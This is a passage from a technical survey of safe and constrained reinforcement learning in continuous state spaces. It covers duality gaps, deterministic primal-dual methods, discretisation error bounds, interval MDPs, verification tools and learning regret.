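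In the one-state example, the per-step Lagrangian is 1 − λ/2 if the policy always takes the costly action and λ/2 if it never does. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal ½. Deterministic policies can earn at most 0 within the budget, which leaves a duality gap of ½. Randomised policies can earn ½, which closes the gap. If the state is instead uniformly distributed, a deterministic policy can also close it.

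Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for randomised policies when states and actions lie in compact subsets of R^n and R^m and rewards are bounded. The result isn't obvious, because V_r is not a concave function of the policy. The proof goes through occupancy measures, as in the finite case, with integrals in place of sums:

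1. A policy's reward is V_r(π) = (1/(1−γ)) ∫ r(s,a) ν^π(ds,da), which is linear in its occupancy measure ν^π. The same goes for its cost, so the CMDP is a linear program with infinitely many unknowns.
2. The set of occupancy measures is convex. Given optimal policies for two different budgets, some third policy has the average of their occupancy measures, and therefore the average of their rewards and costs.
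3. The best reward, as a function of the budget, is therefore concave. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, the gap is zero if Slater's condition also holds, meaning that some policy stays strictly below the budget.

Slater's condition also bounds the optimal multiplier. Rozada and colleagues recall that if some policy satisfies the constraint with slack ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most the difference between the optimal constrained return and that policy's return, divided by ξ. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, the multiplier is at most 100.

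Writing "never enter an unsafe state" as a CMDP requires a budget of zero, which violates the condition because no policy can have negative cost. In a one-step problem with actions a in [0,1], reward √a and cost a, a zero budget forces a = 0, so the optimal reward is zero. But for λ ≥ ½ the upper bound is D(λ) = 1/(4λ), which approaches zero only as λ grows without limit. At any finite λ, the agent still chooses a positive action and so accepts some danger. An algorithm that tunes a multiplier is therefore a poor fit for state-wise safety with certainty.

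In practice, engineers search only among policies that a given network can represent, and this restriction can bring the gap back. If the network in the uniform-state example ignored its input and always chose one of the two actions, the gap would again be ½. Paternain and colleagues therefore require that the network can approximate every policy closely. For each policy π, there must be parameters θ such that the integral of |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| over actions is at most ε in every state. They prove that the integrated absolute difference between the two policies' occupancy measures is then at most ε/(1−γ), so the errors stay bounded over time, and that a class with small enough ε makes the loss of reward arbitrarily small.

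The bound on the occupancy error can be large, although its section is titled "There is (almost) no price to pay by parametrizing the policies". With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1, which allows values to differ by 50 out of a possible 100. The criterion is also twice the total variation distance, so two deterministic policies are as far apart as possible even if their steering angles differ by only a thousandth of a degree. Deterministic networks therefore need a different argument.

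### Why the right price is not enough

A zero gap means that the dual problem gives the right optimal value, but not necessarily a safe policy. In the one-state example, both actions have a net reward of zero at the best multiplier, λ = 1, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including the one that costs twice the budget. The agent always takes the costly action when λ is slightly below 1 and never takes it when λ is slightly above 1. An algorithm that raises λ after going over budget and lowers it after staying under budget can switch between these two policies forever. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline in the benchmark studies, also adjusts a multiplier during training.

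The tie remains when the state is uniformly distributed, but it disappears once the reward varies with the state. If the costly action earns s, the best multiplier is ½ and the net reward is s − ½. The agent then takes the costly action when s > ½ (the tied state s = ½ has probability zero), and its cost is exactly ½ per step. The continuous problem is easier than the finite one here because smooth variation in the rewards makes the best response to a multiplier almost unique.

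*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed weighting of the rewards singles out an acceptable policy. A robot must monitor two regions, R1 and R2, which it can reach only through a third, R0. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. An optimal policy is to choose between the two permitted moves with equal probability, so that the robot spends a third of its time in each region.

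Each requirement now gets a multiplier. If the larger multiplier exceeds 1, the best response is to stay forever in the region whose requirement it multiplies. If both are below 1, the robot spends half its time in R0, which leaves at most a quarter each for R1 and R2 if it divides the rest evenly. If both equal 1, all three regions are worth the same, so every policy is a best response, including one that never leaves R1.

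Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by treating the multipliers as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy π(s,λ) for all values of the multipliers λ. During deployment, the multipliers keep changing. Every T₀ steps, a region's multiplier falls if the robot has recently spent more than the required time there and rises if it has spent less. The robot stays in R1 until R1's multiplier has dropped, then moves on. They prove that the long-run averages satisfy every requirement with probability one, and that the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size of the multiplier updates and B bounds how far any single reward can be from its required average. In the monitoring task B is ⅔, so η = 0.1 gives a loss of at most about 0.02.

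This is a good solution for monitoring, but it would be alarming for collisions. The guarantee covers only the average over an unlimited run, so the robot may exceed the limit for a long stretch and make up for it later.

### A primal-dual method for deterministic policies

Rozada and colleagues instead look for a single deterministic policy, with an algorithm called D-PGPD (deterministic policy gradient primal-dual). They start from Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem that the value image of the deterministic policies is convex in a non-atomic MDP. For any two deterministic policies, there is therefore a third whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs, even though its actions are generally not the averages of their actions. Paternain and colleagues' proof does not apply directly, because the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set. But step 2 of the proof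 requires only that the value image be convex, so the duality gap is zero for deterministic policies as well.

To break ties, D-PGPD adds a small penalty on large actions and another on large multipliers. Let V_g(π) = d − V_c(π) be the unspent budget. The regularised Lagrangian is

L_τ(π,λ) = V_r(π) + λV_g(π) − (τ/2) E[ Σₜ γᵗ‖aₜ‖² ] + (τ/2)λ²,

which the policy tries to maximise and the multiplier to minimise. Each iteration k updates both:

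π_{k+1}(s) = argmax_a [ A_k(s,a) − (1/2η)‖a − π_k(s)‖² ]

λ_{k+1} = λ_k − η( V_g(π_k) + τλ_k ), cut off at 0 and at a fixed maximum.

Here A_k(s,a) is the advantage of action a, which is how much the regularised return improves if the agent takes a once in state s and then follows π_k. The second term in the policy update keeps the new action close to the old one. The multiplier λ rises when the policy exceeds the cost limit. For example, with λ = 2, η = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, exceeding the limit by 0.5 raises λ to 2.048.

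The convergence proof requires the action value, which is the expected return from taking a given action and then following the policy, to be Lipschitz in the action. It also requires the regularised action value to be concave in the action after subtracting τ₀‖a − π₀(s)‖² for some τ₀ smaller than τ. If the regularised action value is concave without this subtraction (τ₀ = 0), then after on the order of ε⁻⁶ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, the last policy is within ε of the optimal reward and exceeds the budget by at most ε. If τ₀ is positive, an error proportional to τ₀ remains however long the algorithm runs.

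One step of the proof needs repair. To show that the regularised problem has a saddle point, a pair (π,λ) that neither update can improve, Rozada and colleagues argue that zero is always an optimal multiplier. In the example with reward s, however, the optimal multiplier is ½. A standard minimax theorem still guarantees a saddle point if the value image, with the action penalty as a third coordinate, is compact as well as convex.

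When the dynamics are unknown, D-PGPD estimates the action values from simulated runs, and the number of runs needed to reach an error of ε grows like ε⁻¹⁸. Halving the error would multiply the number of runs by 2¹⁸, or about 260,000. Rozada and colleagues present this as the first such bound for constrained MDPs with continuous spaces and acknowledge that it could be improved.

They tested the method in simulation on a fluid and on an agent moving in a plane. The agent has four state variables (two positions and two velocities) and tries to reach the origin by choosing its acceleration in two directions. The fluid follows Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of flow, which they discretised at ten points. The controller acts at all ten points to bring the velocity to zero.

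| Task | What the budget mainly limits | Budget | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, known dynamics | squared velocity | 90 | 2,000 |
| Navigation, unknown dynamics | absolute velocity | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Navigation in a zone | 100 for each step outside one quadrant | 200 | 50,000 |
| Fluid control | total control effort | 20 | 10,000 |

In the last three tasks, Rozada and colleagues averaged 50 runs and compared D-PGPD with PGDual, an earlier dual method. D-PGPD's oscillations died down and it settled on policies within the budget, while PGDual kept oscillating and exceeded the budget in several episodes. The two earned similar rewards in the second and fourth tasks, but D-PGPD earned more in the zone task, partly because PGDual had not converged. Rozada and colleagues give only learning curves, not final returns or violation rates, so it is hard to say how large the differences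 are.

In the first task, the algorithm did far better than its theory guarantees. With η = τ = 0.01 and τ₀ = 0, the proven rate would remove only about 18% of the initial error in 2,000 iterations, yet both the exact version and a version with approximate action values met the budget by the end. When the step size was too large, the oscillations never stopped and the policy repeatedly exceeded the budget.

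The navigation tasks are also unusually noisy. In one time step, a unit of acceleration moves the agent by 0.00125, while the noise shifts each position coordinate by about 1. This noise makes the MDP non-atomic and smooths the action values. In the zone task, the target is the corner of the permitted quadrant, where symmetric noise would put the agent outside the quadrant three quarters of the time. The budget of 200 allows two discounted steps outside, so even a policy that meets the budget is not safe at every step.

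### How plausible is concavity?

The Lipschitz assumption is mild when the noise has a density. If the point robot has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, then moving the action by a small amount δ changes the discounted future value by at most about 36δ, even beside the cliff.

Concavity is a much stronger requirement. It holds in linear systems with concave quadratic rewards and linear policies, the standard textbook case in control. It fails when there is an obstacle to steer around. In the earlier example of the post, a concave action value that is equally high at a = −1 (left) and a = 1 (right) must be at least as high at a = 0, so driving into the post would be at least as good as avoiding it.

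D-PGPD allows for some lack of concavity through τ₀. To see how large τ₀ must be here, suppose avoiding the post is worth G, the robot collides if its action plus Gaussian noise lies between −½ and ½, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1. The action value is then an S-shaped curve near a = ½, and its upward curvature reaches 0.24G/σ², or about 24G. Subtracting τ₀a² lowers the curvature by 2τ₀, so τ₀ must be at least about 12G. Since τ is larger than τ₀, the penalty (τ/2)a² on an action of 0.7, which clears the post comfortably, is at least about 3G. This is three times the benefit of avoiding the post, so the regularised optimum is to drive into it. Less noise requires an even larger τ₀, and without noise the curve has a jump, so no τ₀ can make it concave.

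The theorem still holds here, but its error term is larger than the value of avoiding the collision. D-PGPD's guarantees therefore suit regulation tasks, such as holding a temperature or damping a flow, much better than navigation among obstacles. The theory probably does not cover the zone task either, because the cost jumps at the zone's boundary. D-PGPD's success on that task is evidence that the algorithm can work where the proof does not apply.

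### Training with noise and deploying without it

In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) object that D-PGPD never randomises and so depends on the environment's own noise for exploration. (D-PGPD's sample-based version gets some variety from a simulator that can start in any state with any action, but a physical robot can't be started this way.) Their algorithm, C-PG, instead trains a noisy policy and switches the noise off at the end to get a deterministic one.

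Action-based exploration adds fresh noise to the network's chosen action at every step. Parameter-based exploration adds noise to the network's parameters once before each run, so the robot follows a deterministic policy throughout the run. In both cases, C-PG alternates between gradient steps on the policy and on the multipliers, and penalises large multipliers to damp the oscillations.

Switching off the noise changes the expected reward and each expected cost by at most

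Lσ√m,

where σ is the noise level, m is the number of disturbed quantities and L is a Lipschitz constant. With L = 10, σ = 0.01 and four motors, the bound is 0.2. A designer who needs a cost of at most 5 after deployment could therefore train with a budget of 4.8, plus a margin for imperfect training. For parameter-based exploration, m is the number of parameters, so a network with 10,000 of them has √m = 100 and needs far smaller noise for the same bound. For action-based exploration, m is only the dimension of the action, but L grows with the length of the run. Reducing σ has its own price, since with less noise in the actions the usual gradient estimates become more erratic.

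The Lipschitz condition rules out the cases in which the policy must be random. Suppose an action a > 0 earns 1 and costs 1, any other action earns and costs nothing, and the budget is ½ per step. A policy that adds symmetric noise to a = 0 meets the budget exactly. Without the noise, it earns nothing. If training had left the mean slightly above zero, the policy without noise would cost twice the budget.

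Montenegro and colleagues assume gradient domination instead of concavity in the actions. This means that wherever the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the policy's parameters is small, the policy is close to the best one, up to a fixed allowance. Training the noisy policy to within ε plus the allowance of the optimum takes between ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻⁶ samples, up to logarithmic factors, depending on the strength of this assumption. Halving ε then takes 16 to 64 times as many samples, compared with about 260,000 times for D-PGPD, although the two results rest on different assumptions.

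The post is also a problem for this assumption. Suppose the policy's only parameter is its steering action a. At a = 0 the gradient is zero by symmetry, but the robot drives straight into the post. The allowance must therefore be at least as large as the full value of avoiding the post. In practice, random errors in the gradient would soon push the policy to one side. Training could stay stuck for longer at a policy that stops in front of the post, if every small change to that policy leads to a collision.

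## Replacing the continuous space with a finite model

The convergence proofs for D-PGPD and C-PG rely on assumptions that fail when a robot has to steer around an obstacle. Gridding does not need those assumptions. An engineer divides the continuous space into cells, solves the finite MDP whose states are the cells, and uses the solution on the real system. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

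### From cells to a policy

Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, set out the construction in a general form.

1. Cut the state space into cells B₁, …, B_M. If the space is unbounded, one overflow cell holds everything outside a large box. Replace the actions with a finite list that has a member close to every possible action.
2. Pick a representative point yᵢ in each cell.
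3. Compute the probability P(j|i,a) that action a takes the system from yᵢ into cell Bⱼ. (One can also average over starting points in Bᵢ.)
4. Solve the finite MDP, for example by value iteration.
5. Carry the policy back. At a real state x, look up the cell that contains x and take that cell's action.

Suppose the point robot has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 and the cells are 0.1 wide. If it tries to hold its position at the centre of a cell, it stays in that cell with probability 0.38 and moves to each neighbouring cell with probability 0.24. The finite model uses these probabilities for every position in the cell, although a robot near the right-hand boundary is much more likely to cross it.

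### The error in a safety probability

Suppose the robot must stay in a safe set K for T steps. Let pₖ(x) be the highest probability with which a policy can keep it in K for k more steps, starting from x. Then p₀ = 1 on K, and

pₖ₊₁(x) = maxₐ ∫_K q(x′|x,a) pₖ(x′) dx′,

where q(x′|x,a) is the probability density of the next state. The gridded calculation is the same with yᵢ in place of x. Its error depends on three further quantities:

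- D, the volume of K;
- δ, the cell size, meaning the largest distance between two points of one cell;
- L, a Lipschitz constant of the density in the current state, so that |q(x′|x,a) − q(x′|y,a)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x′ and a.

Replacing x with yᵢ changes the density by at most Lδ at each x′. Since pₖ is at most 1 and K has volume D, the integral changes by at most LDδ. Any error already in pₖ enters through a weighted average whose weights sum to at most 1, so it doesn't grow. Each step therefore adds at most LDδ, and after T steps the error is at most T·L·D·δ. To keep it below ε, it is enough to choose

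δ = ε/(T·L·D).

The argument also applies to the gridded policy. If the calculation gives a safety probability of 0.97 and ε is 0.1, the real robot stays safe with probability at least 0.87 when it follows that policy.

If ε = 0.1, T = 10 and L = D = 1 on a unit cube, then δ = 0.01. This requires about 100 cells per dimension when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, or 10⁴ cells in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. In six dimensions, at eight bytes per value, the values alone take up eight terabytes, and a full transition table has 10²⁴ entries per action. With Euclidean distance, the cells must be narrower by a factor of √6, so there are 216 times as many.

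L = 1 is also optimistic. For the point robot with noise of standard deviation 0.1, L is about 24 on a line and about 24,000 in six dimensions. Much of this is an artefact of bounding the density point by point. Because pₖ lies between 0 and 1, one can replace LDδ with the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions from two points in the same cell. For this robot, that distance is at most 4δ in any number of dimensions. On a line with D = 1, this reduces the number of cells required from 2,400 to 400.

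Without noise, even this bound is useless, because two different next positions have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are. Kara and colleagues therefore also use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Two positions a millimetre apart then have a distance of 0.001 instead of 1. For discounted costs on a compact state space, they prove that the gridded policy costs at most

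2L_c δ / ((1−γ)²(1−γL_p))

more than the optimum. L_c is the Lipschitz constant of the cost in the state, and L_p bounds the factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two starting points.

The bound requires the cost to have a Lipschitz constant. A cost of 1 in the drop and 0 elsewhere has none, so the cost has to rise gradually before the edge. If it rises from 0 to 1 over ten centimetres, then L_c = 10 per metre, and with γ = 0.9 and L_p = 1 the bound is 20,000δ, with δ in metres. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 then requires cells five micrometres wide. The bound also requires γL_p < 1, so at γ = 0.9 it doesn't apply to dynamics that stretch distances by more than about 11% per step.

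### A lower bound for deterministic algorithms

These bounds are upper limits on the error, so one might hope that a smarter algorithm needs far less computation. In the worst case it doesn't. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, consider algorithms that can ask for the exact cost and transition density at any points they choose, one after another. The state space is an n-dimensional unit cube, the action space is an m-dimensional one, and both functions are Lipschitz. To find the optimal value function to within ε, an algorithm needs at least on the order of

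(1/((1−γ)ε))^(2n+m)

queries if the MDP satisfies a mixing condition, and at least on the order of

(1/((1−γ)²ε))^(2n+m)

without that condition. The exponent is 2n + m because the density is a function of the next state, the current state and the action. With six state dimensions and two action dimensions it is 14, so halving ε multiplies the number of queries by about 16,000.

In their proof, Chow and Tsitsiklis construct two MDPs that an algorithm cannot distinguish if it makes too few queries. In the first, the next state is uniformly distributed regardless of the agent's action. They divide the (2n+m)-dimensional domain of the density into small cubes of width δ, most of which contain no queries. To build the second MDP, they add a small pyramid to the density in some of these empty cubes where the next state has a low cost, and subtract one in others where it has a high cost. The pyramids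 can have a height of about δ without breaking the Lipschitz condition, and they lower the total cost by an amount of order δ/(1−γ). The algorithm receives the same answers for both MDPs and returns the same values, so its error exceeds ε on at least one of them unless δ is below the order of (1−γ)ε.

The mixing condition requires a set of states that the system can reach in one step, with at least a minimum density, from every state and under every action. A robot that never gets up after a fall violates this condition unless each of its actions risks a fall. The proof without mixing uses an MDP with a high-cost region that appears inescapable but has an exit in the empty cubes. If there is only one action, swapping the costs makes this exit lead from a safe region into a dangerous one. A small probability of leaving at each step matters more over a long horizon, which explains the extra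 factor of 1−γ.

Chow and Tsitsiklis also remarked in their 1989 paper that the bounds carry over to the problem of finding an ε-optimal policy. In *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”* (2007), they retracted the argument for this, though they still thought the claim "most likely to be true". The case of a single action shows why the argument fails, because the optimal policy is then known without any queries, yet computing its value still takes on the order of (1/ε)^(2n) of them. So the theorem applies to computing how safe a system is, but it doesn't rule out finding a good policy with fewer queries.

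Gridding essentially achieves the lower bound. *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1988) starts on a coarse grid, runs a fixed number of rounds of value iteration, and uses the result as the starting guess on a grid with cells half as wide. In one dimension, each grid takes four times as much computation as the one before, so all the coarser grids together add only a third to the computation for the finest. With mixing, the algorithm is optimal up to a constant factor. Smoother problems, with bounds on higher derivatives, would have a lower exponent, but it would still grow with the dimension.

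### Random grids

Chow and Tsitsiklis's adversary has to know where the queries will fall. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, draws them at random. He considers MDPs with a continuous state but finitely many actions, and assumes that:

- the state space is the d-dimensional unit cube;
- the reward is a Lipschitz function of the state;
- the next state has a bounded density, which is Lipschitz in the current state;
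- the bounds and Lipschitz constants grow at most polynomially with d.

The algorithm draws N uniform random states s₁, …, s_N once and runs value iteration on them, with

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₖ wₖ V(sₖ) ],

where the weight wₖ is p(sₖ|s,a) divided by the sum of these densities over the sample. The formula works for any state s, so there is no need to interpolate between sample points. Interpolation would bring the curse back. The expected error in one round is at most of order d/√N, so N has to grow like d²/ε². Each round compares all pairs of sample points, which gives a total cost of order d⁴/ε⁴ for a fixed discount factor and number of actions. Doubling the dimension multiplies this by 16, whereas on a regular grid it squares the number of cells.

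The curse of dimensionality remains when the action space is continuous, because solving such an MDP includes maximising an arbitrary Lipschitz function of many variables as a special case. Random search doesn't make that maximisation easier in the worst case.

The assumption about the constants is much more restrictive than it looks. Each dimension multiplies the peak density of the point robot's noise by about 4, so the bound on the density grows like 4^d. Random samples also become less likely to land where the robot will probably go next. Nearly all of its next positions lie within 0.2 of its target in each coordinate. Out of 10,000 uniform random points, about 40 fall in that region in six dimensions, but almost certainly none do in twenty.

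Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, proved that in Rust's class of problems, all but a vanishing fraction of the state variables must behave almost like independent uniform random numbers. Sampling from a better distribution doesn't help much. According to Bray (2021), in *Rust’s Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density*, at most on the order of log d of the d state variables can then depend meaningfully on the previous state or action. A robot's joint angles and velocities all depend on their previous values, so random grids are of little use for robots with many joints. Their guarantee also bounds only the expected error, not the error for the particular sample drawn.

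### Q-learning on a grid

Q-learning is a standard method for learning action values without knowing the transition kernel. Kara and colleagues run it on cells. When the agent is at x in cell i, takes action a, pays the cost c(x,a) and lands in cell j, it updates

Q(i,a) ← (1−α) Q(i,a) + α [ c(x,a) + γ min_b Q(j,b) ],

where α is one divided by one plus the number of visits to this cell and action.

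The usual convergence proof doesn't apply, because the sequence of cells is not a Markov process. The robot's position within a cell depends on how it got there and affects where it goes next. Kara and colleagues treat the cell as a partial observation of the true state. They prove that the table converges to the optimal action values of a finite MDP of the kind described above. The averaging weights within each cell of that MDP are the long-run frequencies of the exploring agent's positions.

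This requires the agent to try every action in every cell infinitely often and its exploration to have a unique long-run distribution. If costs are continuous and bounded and the transition kernel is weakly continuous, the loss from using the learned policy tends to zero as the cells shrink. Weak continuity is a mild condition that holds even for noise-free continuous dynamics, but it doesn't give a rate of convergence. On a compact state space in d dimensions, Lipschitz conditions give an error proportional to M^(−1/d) for M cells, so halving the error in six dimensions takes 64 times as many cells.

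Averaging within cells is risky near an edge. Suppose a fifth of a cell's width lies over the drop, but the exploring robot spends only 1% of its time in that cell over the drop. If the cost is 1 over the drop and 0 elsewhere, the table records an average of 0.01. A policy that later drives along the edge may incur a much higher cost. The theorem excludes this cost function because it is discontinuous, but a steep continuous one causes the same problem until the cells are narrow compared with the region where the cost rises. A robot that cannot recover from a fall also fails the exploration condition, because once it falls it can no longer try actions while standing.

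Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, give error rates for unbounded state spaces, where the overflow cell has infinite width. They require a stability condition like Yu's for unbounded costs, with a power of the distance as the weight. Under every action,

E[|x′|^k] ≤ (1−α)|x|^k + b

for some k > 1, 0 < α ≤ 1 and b ≥ 0. The system then seldom enters the overflow cell. Given a Lipschitz cost and a kernel that is Lipschitz in total variation, the error on a line is proportional to M^(−(1−1/k)). For k = 2, halving it takes four times as many cells instead of the two that suffice on a bounded interval. In n dimensions the planning error falls like M^(−(1/n−1/k)), which requires k > n. With n = 6 and k = 12, halving it takes 4,096 times as many cells.

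A planner can place each representative point at a median of its cell, but a learner must use the weights that its exploration produces. Biçer and colleagues prove the rate for Q-learning only on a line, with a slightly larger constant.

### Putting the error into the transition probabilities

The bound T·L·D·δ applies the worst error anywhere in the space to every cell. An interval MDP instead bounds the error separately for each cell. For each cell s, action a and next cell s′, it stores the lowest and highest probability of moving to s′ from any point of s. Cells that are even partly unsafe count as unsafe, and in the model the robot never leaves them. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) calls such a model sound if, for every point of every safe cell, the true distribution over next cells is among those the model allows.

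Robust value iteration assumes the worst distribution in this set:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′) Vₖ(s′),

where P ranges over the distributions that respect the intervals. The minimum is easy to compute. Give each next cell its lower bound, then hand out the remaining probability starting with the worst cell, filling each one up to its upper bound.

Suppose the point robot has noise uniform between −1 and 1 metre and a wall at 2 metres. The cells are the drop (x < 0), the edge cell from 0 to 1, and the far cell from 1 to 2. The robot can hold its position or step half a metre to the right. If it steps right from x = 0, it falls with probability 0.25, and if it steps right from x = 0.5 or beyond, it never falls. The probability of falling when stepping right from the edge cell therefore lies in the interval [0, 0.25].

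After one round, the edge cell has value 0.75 and the far cell has value 1, because no single disturbance can carry the robot from the far cell into the drop. The second round for stepping right from the edge cell is as follows.

| Next cell | Interval | Value after round one | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | [0, 0.25] | 0 | 0.25 |
| Edge | [0.25, 0.5] | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Far | [0.25, 0.75] | 1 | 0.25 |

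The lower bounds account for half the probability. The other half is split, with 0.25 going to the drop and 0.25 to the edge cell. The new value is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. Holding gives only 0.375, so the robot should step right.

This is a certified lower bound on the probability of surviving two steps from anywhere in the edge cell. The proof is by induction. Suppose Vₖ is a valid lower bound for k steps in every cell. From any point x of cell s, the true next-cell distribution is one of those in the minimum, so the true chance of surviving k + 1 steps is at least Vₖ₊₁(s). The finite list of actions does no harm here, because the robot really can take each of them. (An upper bound on what the best controller could achieve would have to cover the actions between them as well.)

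The true probability for this policy is about 0.72 at x = 0, and it is 1 at the other end of the cell. A plain grid with the representative at x = 0.5 gives 1, because the robot never falls from there. Subtracting the total variation error of 0.25 per step leaves a guarantee of only 0.5. The interval MDP gives a higher guarantee, but it is still below 0.72 because the model lets the robot land at the worst point of the edge cell after every step. Splitting the edge cell in two raises this guarantee to about 0.69.

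The certificate is valid only if the intervals contain the true transition probabilities. If a numerical optimiser finds a local maximum of a transition probability instead of the global one, the interval is too narrow and the bound may be false. Overestimating the reachable set does not make the bound false, since it only widens the intervals. A shield can use the same table to decide which actions to allow.

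### Less pessimistic intervals

Intervals also allow distributions that the real system cannot produce. In a two-dimensional example, Gracia and Lahijanian split the noise into five parts, each with probability 1/5. The first part takes the system into cell 1 or 2, the second into cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6. No cell is certain to receive any probability, so all the lower bounds are zero. The interval MDP therefore allows cells 5 and 6 both to have probability zero, although the fifth part of the noise always leads to one of them.

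Gracia and Lahijanian propose a set-valued MDP, which assigns probability 1/5 to each pair of adjacent cells and assumes the worst cell within each pair. Suppose the six cells have values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The interval MDP can put probability 1/5 on the first cell and 2/5 on each of the next two, for a worst-case value of 0.24. The set-valued MDP gives the average of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.4. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and the same split of the noise, the interval MDP allows every distribution that the set-valued MDP allows. Computing the worst case of the set-valued MDP also requires no linear programming, but the model has to store a list of cells for every part of the noise.

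### Tools and benchmarks

A yearly friendly competition compares software for such problems. The 2025 edition introduced two tools that build interval MDPs, IMPaCT and IntervalMDP.jl, both of which can run on graphics processors. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, list benchmarks with up to 50 continuous variables, but supply reduced versions because tools that discretise the state space often scale poorly to higher dimensions. The grids they specify for two of these benchmarks show how quickly the tables grow. The last column is the number of cells squared times the number of actions.

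| Reduced benchmark | State dimensions | Cells | Actions | Transition intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot, coarse grid | 2 | 400 | 121 | 19 million |
| Patrol robot | 2 | 1,600 | 441 | 1.1 billion |
| Autonomous vehicle, coarse grid | 3 | 6,800 | 30 | 1.4 billion |
| Autonomous vehicle | 3 | 13,600 | 99 | 18 billion |

At 16 bytes per interval, storing all the intervals for the last row takes almost 300 gigabytes. AMYTISS, an older tool in the competition, can recompute transition probabilities as needed, which saves memory but takes longer.

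The full vehicle benchmark has seven continuous variables, and the reduced version works with a coarse grid because its position noise is large. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8 per step, twice the farthest the vehicle can drive in that time, which smooths the transition probabilities enough for cells 0.5 wide. A real car's position is far more predictable over a tenth of a second, so it would need a much finer grid.

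Another tool, SySCoRe, first reduces the number of state variables and then proves a probabilistic link between the original system and its finite model. Unlike T·L·D·δ, its error doesn't grow in proportion to the horizon, so it can give useful bounds even for tasks with no time limit.

PRoTECT verifies safety without a grid by searching for a barrier certificate. This is a polynomial that is low (at most g) where the system starts and high (at least h) in the unsafe region, and whose expected value rises by at most c per step. The probability of becoming unsafe within T steps is then at most (g + cT)/h. On a desktop processor, the tool certified a safety level of 0.95 for a three-dimensional model of automated anaesthesia in 1.9 seconds, and 0.999 for a four-dimensional model of a heated building in 2.2 seconds. A grid with 100 cells per dimension would have 100 million cells for that building.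 But PRoTECT doesn't design controllers, and it needs polynomial dynamics. The search can also fail when the system is safe. Gracia and Lahijanian regard barrier certificates as more conservative than finite models.

The competition report uses simulation to estimate the probability of very rare accidents in high dimensions. In its example, two cars, each with five state variables, change into the same lane, and one can detect the other within a certain zone. Widening the zone reduced the estimated collision probability from 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary simulation gave a similar figure for the first case but recorded no collisions for the three widest zones. The lower figures come from a method that concentrates computation on runs that come close to a collision. They are statistical estimates and not certified bounds, but a grid over these ten variables would need 10²⁰ cells at 100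 per dimension.

### When the dynamics are unknown

Every method so far except Q-learning needs the transition kernel. If the kernel is unknown, one can run the system and count how often it moves from one cell to another. Biçer and colleagues note that planning with these frequencies gives the same result in the limit as Q-learning on the grid. The frequencies aren't enough for a certificate, because they converge to an average over the points the system visited in each cell, while a sound interval must cover the worst point in the cell.

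A data-driven method has to assume something about the points it has not observed. One option is to assume a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. If the constant is 1 and there is no noise, a single observed transition determines the next state from any other point in a cell 0.1 wide to within 0.1. If a patch of ice makes the true constant 5, intervals computed with a constant of 1 are too narrow, and the data may not reveal this. Another option is a Gaussian process model, which predicts the dynamics and gives an uncertainty at each point. This uncertainty is valid only if the true dynamics are about as smooth as the model assumes. IMPaCT and IntervalMDP.jl can both work with finite models built this way.

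Gracia and Lahijanian's construction also assumes that the disturbances are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and methods that estimate this distribution from samples rely on this too. A gust of wind that lasts for several steps violates this assumption unless the wind speed is made part of the state, which adds a dimension to the grid.

Finally, the intervals must allow for sampling error. Suppose an engineer can reset the patrol robot to a chosen point and try each action there 1,000 times. For a single transition probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.05 at 99% confidence. For all 1.1 billion intervals to be correct at once with the same confidence, the margin must be about 0.11. The whole experiment takes about 700 million trials. The resulting safety bound holds with 99% confidence, which is weaker than the certainty that a known kernel provides.

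## How much data learning needs

The patrol robot's 700 million trials assumed an engineer who could place it anywhere and try any action there. A robot that learns from its own runs has to reach each state by itself, and it loses reward whenever it tries something worse than the best action. Regret measures this loss. Suppose the agent runs K episodes of H steps each and follows policy πₖ in episode k, which starts in state sₖ. Its regret is

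R_K = Σₖ [ V⋆(sₖ) − V^{πₖ}(sₖ) ],

where the values are now expected total rewards over H steps, without discounting. The agent learns if its average regret R_K/K tends to zero. A related measure, sample complexity, is the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of optimal with high probability. Chen and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, a regret bound implies a bound on sample complexity.

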